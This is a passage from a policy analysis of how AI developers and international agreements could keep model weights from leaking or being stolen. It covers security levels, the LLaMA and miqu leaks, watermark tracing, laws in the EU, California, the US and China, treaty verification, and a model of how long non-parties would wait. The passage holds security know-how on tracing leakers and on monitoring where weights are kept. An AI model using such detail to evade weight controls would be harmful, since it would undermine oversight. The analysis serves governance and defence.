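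Anthropic recommends stronger protection for the industry than its own. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company wants developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and that it refers to RAND's level 4.

Outside judgements are similar. According to Faisal's article, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that two people familiar with security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but the company's own August report supports a similar one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3.

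Other developers may protect their weights less well. Bengio and colleagues found that some had committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitments on security. A company without a public commitment might still have good security, but a government would have little reason to assume so.

Recent incidents suggest that skilled outsiders can sometimes break into AI companies. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They used Anthropic's Claude as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Such programmes are a sign of good practice, since RAND includes them at level 2, and breaking into a company's systems is still a long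 way from taking its weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the unauthorised group that reached Claude Mythos in April used access Anthropic had given a contractor. The incident shows that a company's security depends partly on the outsiders it trusts.

### How long the highest level would take

In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was impossible at the time and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a non-profit task force that wants leading laboratories to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft, from March 2026, focuses on work that companies must start years ahead, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add protections.

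The date is a target, not a forecast. The task force aims only to make level 5 available, meaning that a company could put it in place within six months of deciding to. A model that prompted the decision could spend those six months under weaker protection, unless the company paused work on it.

The task force doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against the most capable states. Bengio and colleagues agree that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, though companies could make some other improvements quickly.

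An agreement signed in 2026 could therefore reasonably require level 3 from the leading companies soon, but not level 5. Level 3 would give some protection against criminals and careless staff, but the most capable intelligence services would still have a good chance of stealing the weights. If those services belonged to parties to the agreement, non-parties might still not get the weights, since a state that stole them would have reasons not to share them.

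### Tracing a leaker

A developer that sends weights to several recipients may be able to identify a leaker by giving each recipient a personal download link, as Meta did with LLaMA, and checking any link that appears in a leak against its records. This only works if the leaker is careless enough to include the link.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the weights. In one simple design, the developer picks a million weights and raises or lowers each by a tiny amount, in a different random pattern for each recipient. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from it. To test a recipient, the developer reverses the sign of each difference where that recipient's pattern lowered the weight, then averages the results. The average is close to the tiny amount for the leaker's pattern and close to zero for everyone else's.

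The pattern can survive quantisation. Suppose the rounding errors are typically ten times as large as the change to each weight. If the errors are independent of the pattern, averaging over a million weights shrinks their effect by a factor of 1,000, the square root of a million. The remaining error is a hundredth of the change the developer is looking for.

Tracing can deter a leak only if recipients know about it and expect consequences. For the same reason, RAND's level 3 recommendations include telling employees that the company monitors how they use the weights. Neither Meta nor Mistral is known to have publicly punished anyone, so future leakers have little reason to fear consequences.

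Tracing can at best help the developer decide whom to stop trusting before the next release, because it can't recall the leaked copies. It is even less useful against a spy who keeps the weights private, since the developer can only check copies it has seen.

### LLaMA and miqu against the list of protections

RAND cites LLaMA and miqu as evidence that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly. That description is generous to LLaMA, since GPT-3.5 was stronger. Both models reportedly leaked through approved recipients. The table shows how the protections apply to each case.

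| Protection | LLaMA | miqu |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against outside hackers | No help, since Meta sent out the file | No help, since Mistral sent out the file |
| Limits on data leaving the developer | No help, for the same reason | No help, for the same reason |
| Fewer recipients | Would have lowered the risk | Would have lowered it less, since there were already few |
| Encrypted processing or sealed hardware at the recipient | Might have worked, but would have restricted research on the weights | Might have worked, if the customer only needed to run the model |
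| Tracing | The link did not deter the leaker | The watermark did not deter the leaker |

RAND's study covers models that another organisation runs on its own machines, so a developer could in principle require every recipient to meet security level 3. For LLaMA, that would have meant requiring university laboratories to meet a standard that OpenAI and Anthropic were barely reaching three years later.

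Mistral had a more realistic alternative, because business customers can often use a model without having its weights. Mistral could have hosted the model itself or supplied it on hardware that kept the weights encrypted while in use. In the second case, the customer's employee would have had to break the hardware's protection before uploading the weights.

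## Legal texts: what laws and proposed agreements require

Laws in the European Union and California address the security of model weights, and the United States and China have used or drafted export controls on AI models. Several of these texts treat a model differently once its weights are public, so a leak can change the legal obligations of other parties as well as those of the company whose weights leaked. Proposed international agreements focus on training and chips and contain little on weights.

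### The European Union's security duty

The EU's AI Act imposes its security duty only on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also covers accidental leaks and suggests securing the weights, the servers and access to the building.

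The European Commission published a more detailed code of practice in July 2025. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. They must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duty in some other way.

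The code ends a company's duty to protect a model once its weights are public. It also exempts any model that is less capable than some other model with publicly available weights. These exceptions make sense for planned releases, but they apply no matter who made the weights public. Read literally, the code would free every other signatory from its commitment to protect models less capable than the leaked one if one company's best model leaked.

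The exception has some logic, because a thief gains little from a weaker model if a stronger one is free. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at hacking or biology. The Commission could argue that the Act's own duty still applies because it has no such exception, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The Act also exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but leaked weights would not qualify because the developer must publish them under a free and open licence. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

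The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A leak isn't automatically a breach, since a company can have adequate security and still lose its weights. The person who posted the file would instead face claims under other laws, such as contract, trade secret or computer crime law.

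### California's disclosure law

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, making it the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

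These companies must publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law sets no minimum level of security. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that doesn't follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

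Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A California Assembly analysis counts the removal of weights from a company's systems as such an incident, but under the law it counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that found its best model on a torrent would therefore have no duty to report the leak as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. This is a serious gap, because a warning would be most useful before anyone has misused the model.

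California's law treats public information more carefully than the EU code does. It excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, but only if that information is available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A leaked model is a foundation model, so a developer couldn't use the leak to argue that the exclusion covers its own model's dangerous answers.

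The meaning of "unreleased" is less clear. A court could treat a gated release such as LLaMA's as either released or unreleased. *California SB 53* (2025) also acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need further legislation.

### American export rules

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published an export rule that directly controlled model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless they were based in the United States or one of 18 allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing such weights abroad.

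The US AI Diffusion Rule did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so its controls would have covered less each time someone published a stronger model. As in the EU, it is unclear whether a leak counts as publication. American export regulations treat technology as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Anyone can download a leaked model, but its developer hasn't lifted the restrictions. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it, so the question never came up.

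In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. After two weeks it received limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). The company has since offered newer models to the public.

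The order treated using a hosted model as an export, even though the weights stayed with Anthropic. This could restrict distillation, but a licence requirement governs what a company chooses to provide, so it does little to stop theft. Kitson's article also raises the concern that such restrictions help Chinese competitors. That is plausible because customers could still download Chinese models while Anthropic's were unavailable.

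### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American order to Anthropic did restrict that kind of use.

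Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt from export controls, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A leaked model wouldn't have become public in either of those ways, so on this description it would remain controlled. Foreigners could still download it, but a Chinese developer couldn't cite the leak to justify deploying the model abroad without a licence.

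The simplified licensing could matter more. If a company has to apply before publishing a restricted model's weights, the controls could let Beijing block the release. Most leading downloadable models come from China, so such a rule could slow their spread more than any American law. However, the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, which suggests that it doesn't plan to stop many releases.

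The controls were still a draft in early December. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the announcement, so the interim requirement has not stopped leading releases. Neither article describes a duty to protect weights from theft.

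### The American debate over open-weight models

The American debate in 2026 was mostly about the use of Chinese models that anyone could already download. In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report that officials were considering procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure instead of an outright ban. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. The list restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms, so a listing would not by itself remove a model from anyone's computer. None had been listed by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

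Congress and the administration have since favoured competition and publicity. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) covered a September bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, officials discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the idea would become a formal rule.

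On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the most detailed case for action. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which then cost billions of dollars to remove. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running and punishing illicit extraction from American models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

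The Huawei comparison only partly fits. A company can replace the model behind its product more easily than a carrier can replace its radio equipment, but no government can remove the weights from circulation.

If the United States answers Chinese open-weight models with its own, more capabilities will reach non-parties. The committees also concluded that China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, with state support. A release rule between the two countries would therefore require both governments to reverse policies they currently favour, whereas a security duty would protect models their companies already want to keep private.

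### Whether these laws would have covered the known leaks

None of the thresholds in these laws would automatically have covered LLaMA or miqu. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took around 5.5 × 10^23 operations. The EU's threshold is about 18 times higher, and California's about 180 times higher. Miqu started from Llama 2, whose training took around 8.4 × 10^23 operations, and Mistral's further training is very unlikely to have added ten times as much.

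Leaving out models as weak as LLaMA may be acceptable, but a fixed threshold also misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, cites a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that held from early 2023 to late 2026, the number of operations used to train LLaMA would now achieve what once took about 60 times as many, or 3.4 × 10^25. A company could then stay below the EU's threshold while training a model as capable as some the threshold was meant to cover. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but it would first have to learn of them.

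| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Limits on releasing weights | Duty to protect weights | Would leaked weights count as public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | None | Adequate protection for models with systemic risk | Apparently yes, under the code |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Describe security practices and follow them | Unclear |
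| US export rule of January 2025 | Withdrawn | Licence to send some closed weights abroad | Conditions for storing them abroad | Never settled |
| China's draft controls | Draft, with interim registration | Licence for listed technologies, simplified for open source | None reported | Apparently no |

### Copyright and liability after a leak

Meta and Anlatan both based their takedown notices on copyright, probably because American law gives copyright owners a fast way to get material removed without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host such as GitHub avoids liability for what its users post if it promptly removes material after a proper notice, so it has good reason to comply without checking whether the claim is valid. A user who disagrees can send a counter-notice, and the host can then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues.

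It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. American copyright law protects original works by human authors, and the Supreme Court decided in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone doesn't make something original. An automatic training procedure, not a person, sets the value of each weight.

A developer can argue that copyright protects its model's weights because its staff shaped them by choosing the training text, the model's design and the training settings. It can also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright does protect. But choosing the inputs to an automatic process may not make someone the author of its output. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. That case concerned a picture whose owner listed a machine as its only author, so it doesn't settle the question for weights,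 where people make many of the choices. No court appears to have ruled on whether copyright protects weights.

The argument is also awkward for developers, because a company that claims its weights preserve the creative choices in its training data comes close to admitting that they contain copies of other people's work. Many authors and publishers are suing AI companies over such copies.

European law has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment to make. Weights fit it poorly, because a database has to consist of independent items that someone can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others.

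Trade-secret law fits a leak better than copyright does. Weights are valuable because competitors don't have them, and a company that took reasonable steps to keep them secret can sue whoever took or leaked them. But trade-secret law has no quick takedown procedure like the one for copyright, and its protection weakens once the file has spread so widely that it is no longer secret. Someone who downloads the model later without knowing how it became public may not be liable. A company that had sent the weights to many applicants might struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable.

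The developer faces little risk of having to compensate victims of a leaked model. A victim would have to show that the harm came from that model and that better security would have prevented it, and neither is easy. Liability therefore falls mostly on the leaker, who is often anonymous.

An agreement between states could require each party to make websites remove leaked weights above a certain capability, whoever owns them. This would be better than relying on copyright, and it would also cover cases like miqu, where the developer didn't ask for removal. It would not cover private copies or websites in countries outside the agreement.

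### Keeping weights in place so that monitors can count copies

Protecting weights can also help parties to an agreement verify each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods that governments such as the United States and China could use to verify an agreement on AI, but it doesn't propose particular obligations.

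If two states agreed that nobody may use a certain model to design weapons, monitors would have to know about every running copy and confirm that each one had the agreed oversight. One secret copy would defeat the check. After a leak or an open-weight release, nobody can know how many copies exist, so an agreement that limits how parties use a model depends on both a rule about releasing the weights and a duty to keep them secure.

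Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, which they think could be ready in one to five years. This would take more than ordinary company security, because the developer or its own government might want to make a secret copy. The weights would have to be protected even from the people who run the data centres, perhaps with other countries helping to guard them.

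They also consider ways to allow the weights to be moved. One is encrypted processing, but the chips may not be secure enough. Another is to run a small part of the model, such as a single layer, only in a monitored data centre, so that copies elsewhere would be incomplete. This works only if nobody can reconstruct the missing part, and a skilled team might be able to train a replacement.

One proposal for detecting secret training could also protect weights. It would group chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the much larger volume of data needed to train a model across several sites. It would also delay a thief copying the weights, so inspectors could check one physical limit for both purposes.

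Scher and Thiergart also note that an agreement might be unnecessary for a while if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security for weights. A duty to secure weights could therefore partly replace an agreement, as well as being included in one.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Parties would have to put every group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip from 2022, in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

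The draft has no article requiring parties to protect weights or barring them from publishing weights. It keeps chips from non-parties, but a party could apparently publish a model it had trained within the limits. A list of suggested steps that governments could take before an agreement includes improving security for AI projects and working out standards with China for open weights that bear on weapons such as biological ones.

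The omission follows from the draft's purpose, which is to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The drafters think that using existing models would not bring it much closer, because those models are not capable enough. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the training limit by mid-2025, and the drafters accept in their notes that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights. The draft would instead ban large amounts of further training on them. The drafters acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used, an agreement would have to control its use too. They assessed existing models in August 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

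The draft treaty's chip rules would only partly make up for a leak, because someone in a party state could still use sixteen H100s without being monitored. Together, those chips have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for a quantised copy with about 2.3 trillion weights. They could therefore run a leaked model the size of Amazon's Ergo, though not one the size of Kimi K3.

The draft would also require parties to give the treaty's technical body copies of monitored models, including the final version, when it asked for them. That body would have to maintain robust security and protect sensitive information, so the most explicit security duty falls on the inspectors instead of the developers. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of a training facility, which would help, but any transfer of weights to the technical body would give thieves another place to target.

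### The limits proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, take a different approach to weights. They expect major powers to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They also want those powers to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

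One proposed agreement would have states commit not to release the weights of AI models as capable as an expert virologist, because anyone could then use them to help make a biological weapon. It would also require security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable states. Companies would limit who can access the weights and watch for insider threats, while governments would require simulated break-ins and share intelligence about attackers.

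They have two main reasons for not trying to stop superpowers from stealing model weights. First, the effort could take years and would drive away foreign staff, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Second, they consider a public release more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon. They also think extreme secrecy would increase the risk of escalation between superpowers.

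This ranking of the dangers is reasonable, and it is closer to what companies can achieve than a demand for the highest security level. But if an intelligence service steals the weights, keeping them from terrorists depends on that service's security as well as the developer's. The argument therefore works best if the states most likely to steal weights also accept the security duty.

The proposed ban covers only release, so it would not apply if an insider leaked a virologist-level model, even though the leak would have the result the ban is meant to prevent. The threshold also needs to be set soon, and it may already be too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* reported in early 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already outscored experts on numerous virology tests. Open-weight models trail leading systems by only a short time, so some may since have reached those scores, unless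 their developers deliberately removed the knowledge. But high scores don't prove that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, so a ban would need a better test.

### How inspectors could check a security duty

A release rule is much easier to check than a weight-security duty. Anyone can see published weights online, but outsiders may learn that a company protects its weights badly only after a leak, and perhaps not even then.

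There is no accepted method for inspecting weight security. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance among the field's remaining tasks. They ranked standards for simulated attacks by highly skilled testers second in cost-effectiveness.

Physical limits are probably the easiest to check. An inspector can measure the capacity of the cables leaving a building, seal unused ports and install cameras without seeing the weights. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that MIRI's draft quotes. Its inspectors still have to trust that the seals haven't been tampered with and that the state has declared every site.

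Simulated attacks would test the whole system better. But a government is unlikely to let a rival's hackers test its leading laboratory, and a report of their findings would show thieves how to break in. The parties could instead use testers whom both sides trust and share only whether a laboratory passed. A pass would still be weak evidence that the laboratory could keep out the best intelligence services, which may know of flaws that the testers don't.

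Employees know about weaknesses that inspectors would miss, such as colleagues who share passwords. MIRI's draft agreement would offer asylum to people who report violations and protect them from retaliation. The same protections could support a duty to secure model weights, although an employee reporting only sloppy practices is less likely to need asylum.

A duty to secure weights can also conflict with the use of spying to verify compliance. Under MIRI's draft, each party would verify compliance with its own intelligence capabilities, including cyber ones, and would promise not to interfere with the others' lawful use of theirs. If a laboratory blocks a foreign intelligence service from its network, the developer's government and the other side could disagree about whether this is security or concealment. An agreement with a weight-security duty would have to state that parties may defend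 weights against any intrusion, and give inspectors another way to get the information they need.

The duty's wording also affects whether states would report leaks honestly. International lawyers distinguish a promise to achieve a result from a promise to take certain steps. If parties promised that no weights would ever leak, every leak would be a violation, and governments would have a reason to hide it. If they instead promised to take agreed precautions and report leaks quickly, a state that took the precautions could suffer a leak without breaking the agreement. Other parties would then have a better chance of hearing about a leak in time to prepare.

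### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main nuclear treaty, has been in force since 1970 and also began with rules on transfers. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Article III places restrictions on supplying nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons. No article requires parties to guard material or designs against theft.

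A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch contractor to the uranium-enrichment company Urenco. He left for Pakistan in 1975 and took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Dutch government had not authorized the transfer, and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

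Duties to protect nuclear material came later. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980 and mainly covered international transport. States agreed in 2005 to extend it to material and facilities inside their own borders, but the amendment took effect only in 2016. In 2004, soon after Khan's network became public, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to account for and secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. IAEA inspectors routinely check how much nuclear material a state has, but they still review how well the state guards it only when invited.

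This history is a good argument for including a weight-security duty from the start, but the methods used to check nuclear material would mostly fail for weights. Inspectors can detect stolen uranium because it is missing from the stock. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it looks for shortfalls of that size. Copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory would not show a loss.

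Khan's designs are a closer parallel, since they were also information he could copy without anything going missing. But Pakistan then needed years to build working centrifuges and had to buy parts abroad, which gave other governments a chance to notice and intervene. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only a suitable server and could be running the model the same day.

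## Theory: how much a security duty adds to a release rule

A weight-security duty is worth adding to a release rule if it keeps capabilities from non-parties for noticeably longer than the rule would alone. A short calculation shows when it does, but its results depend on guessed rates, because nobody has measured how often people steal weights.

### How long non-parties would wait

Suppose a laboratory in a party state builds the first model with some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks on its own. Non-parties gain that ability through whichever of three channels delivers it first:

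- a developer in a party state publishes the weights of a model with the ability, which has a chance *r* of happening each month
- someone leaks or steals such weights, with a monthly chance *l*
- non-parties get the ability some other way, such as distillation or their own research, with a monthly chance *d*

An event with a one-in-six chance each month takes six months on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average. When several channels are open, their chances add up, so the average wait is 1/(*r* + *l* + *d*) months. Adding the chances slightly overstates the total if two channels could deliver in the same month, but the formula is exact if *r*, *l* and *d* are continuous rates.

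If *r* = 1/6, *l* = 1/60 and *d* = 1/24 per month, the average wait would be six months for releases alone, five years for leaks or thefts alone, and two years for the other routes alone. Six months is near the upper end of the measured open-weight lags. Five years is a guess based on LLaMA and miqu, neither of which was a leading laboratory's best model, and the true figure could be much shorter if some thefts have stayed secret.

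| Channels stopped | Sum of the rates | Average wait | Chance that non-parties still lack the ability after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27/120 | 4.4 months | 7% |
| Leak and theft | 25/120 | 4.8 months | 8% |
| Release | 7/120 | 17.1 months | 50% |
| Release, leak and theft | 5/120 | 24 months | 61% |

Stopping every leak and theft adds only 0.4 months, or about eleven days, while developers are free to publish, but 6.9 months once the parties bar release. The rate of leaks and thefts is the same in both cases, but it makes up 2 of the 27 parts of the total rate in the first case and 2 of 7 in the second.

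The release rule adds 12.7 months by itself, and the release rule and the security duty together add 19.6. An agreement with only a release rule would therefore lose about a third of the possible gain, and one with only a security duty would lose nearly all of it.

### Which assumptions matter

The answer depends most on *d*, the rate at which outsiders get the ability without anyone's weights. The table holds the other two rates constant.

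| Average time for other routes to deliver | Security adds, with release free | Security adds, with release barred |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.2 months | 0.7 months |
| 24 months | 0.4 months | 6.9 months |
| 120 months | 0.5 months | 80 months |

The first row roughly describes an agreement without China. Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of China's, so China would have a similar ability soon after the Americans, with or without a leak. If China joined, the most advanced outsiders would be much further behind and *d* would be lower. The value of a security duty therefore depends heavily on who signs the agreement. The last figure isn't a forecast, since none of these rates would stay the same for ten years.

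In practice, *d* probably rises over time. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models and reports that the size needed for a competitive score fell more than tenfold in a year. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as more developers build advanced models. If *d* starts at 1/24 and doubles every year, the wait with release, leak and theft all stopped falls from 24 months to about 13. Security then adds only 1.7 months to a release ban, although the ban still adds more than six.

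A release ban could also raise *l*. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that stolen weights are worth less to a buyer when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A ban would widen that gap and make theft more tempting. If *l* tripled to 1/20, a ban without a security duty would give 10.9 months instead of 17.1, and stopping leaks and thefts would add 13.1. This is a good reason to negotiate the two obligations together, because a ban on its own makes theft a bigger problem.

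No duty will stop every theft. If it halves *l* while release is barred, the wait rises from 17.1 months to 20, a gain of 2.9 of the possible 6.9 months. The gain also depends on how well the release rule is enforced. If the ban only cuts *r* to 1/24, rather than to zero, even perfect security adds just two months.

The assumption that releases come at random matters much less. If a comparable open-weight model always arrived exactly six months later, stopping leaks and thefts would add about a week with release unrestricted.

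The calculation also treats a theft by one intelligence service as if every non-party had gained the ability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the possibility that states which steal AI secrets would keep them from spreading further. If four in five losses are thefts by states that share the weights with nobody, *l* is only 1/300 for a terrorist group, and security adds 1.8 months to a release ban. The full rate still applies to a rival state that steals the weights.

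### Several laboratories with similar models

The parties to an agreement would probably have several laboratories with models of similar ability, and non-parties need a copy from only one of them. A laboratory with a 1% chance of losing its weights each month has a 79% chance of going two years without a loss (0.99^24). For five such laboratories, the chance that none loses its weights in that time is 30% (0.99^120), so the chance of at least one loss is 70%.

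The five laboratories' combined rate is about 1/20 a month, the same as the tripled rate above, so a release ban alone would again give about 10.9 months. To bring their combined two-year risk down to 10%, each laboratory would have to cut its monthly chance of a leak to about 0.09%, less than a tenth of its starting level.

Improving security at most of the laboratories isn't enough. If four have a 0.1% monthly chance of losing their weights but a careless fifth is at 5%, the chance of at least one loss in two years is 73%, slightly worse than with all five at 1%. A security duty would therefore have to cover every laboratory with a comparable model, and a party with lax enforcement could cancel most of the others' security gains.

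These figures assume that losses are independent. Laboratories often use the same chips and software, so one flaw could expose several at once. If all five lose their weights together or not at all, the two-year risk is 21%, the same as for one laboratory.

### Who thinks security should come first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for stronger security in "Lock Down the Labs", a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that if American laboratories can't protect their weights, they are building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) for the Chinese Communist Party. He also thought safety measures would be pointless if a terrorist or rogue state could steal the model and run it without them.

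Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, makes a more economic argument in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He explained that the weights combine everything expensive about making a model, including computing power, which by one estimate cost $78 million for GPT-4.

Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company can realistically protect its weights even if it can't protect everything. An employee can remember an idea about training and pass it on in a sentence or two, but nobody can do that with a few terabytes of numbers. Almost all uses of a model, including most by the company's own researchers, don't need direct access to the weights.

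The obvious objection to a security duty is that outsiders could copy a model's abilities anyway by distilling it through hosted access. Brundage replies that even if DeepSeek had partly distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, R1 still fell short of OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, so some attackers would still want the weights. That is a fair answer for the very best models, but it is less convincing for an ability that a distilled model can reach a few months later.

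People who put security first usually have in mind a laboratory that keeps its best model private and is well ahead of everyone else. In that case *r* and *d* are both low and the calculation supports them, but it doesn't support them for a model that other developers are about to match and publish.

The time needed to secure weights is a better argument for starting now. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technical obstacle to limiting open releases but expect weight security to take significant effort. Scher and Thiergart include it among the measures that governments would have to begin early. Parties could bring in a release ban within months, but the strongest protections for weights would take years. If they waited for the ban before starting on security, they would lack those protections when they were most valuable.

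Barnett and colleagues looked at five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI. They judged that most need both security and limits on open release, because control could become impossible once a model had spread. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, also combines the two and adds coordinated export controls.

### Who thinks planned release is the channel that counts

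Casper (2025) describes new open-weight models arriving every few weeks in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. At that pace, outsiders seldom have to wait for a theft to get new weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, argues in *Geopolitical Considerations* that rival states can avoid some of the effect of American chip controls if developers publish capable weights, because those states then don't need the chips to train such models themselves.

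A LessWrong post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies this to the American export rule of January 2025 and calls the rule largely symbolic because it exempted published weights. Officials exempted them deliberately because they thought the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". With the rates above, such a rule would affect 2 parts of the total rate and leave 20 unchanged.

This criticism is right about models that open developers are about to match. It is weaker for an ability that no open-weight model is close to having, because open developers have not yet built a model with that ability to release.

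Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks both groups are focused on the wrong channel. In a July 2026 statement, he wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret for China's army. He wants the United States to restrict chips and stop large-scale distillation.

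Anthropic would benefit from less distillation, but the argument makes sense in the calculation, where it means that policy can change *d*. If chip controls halved *d* to 1/48, stopping leaks and thefts with release barred would add 21 months instead of 6.9, making weight security about three times as valuable.

### Who thinks neither duty buys much time

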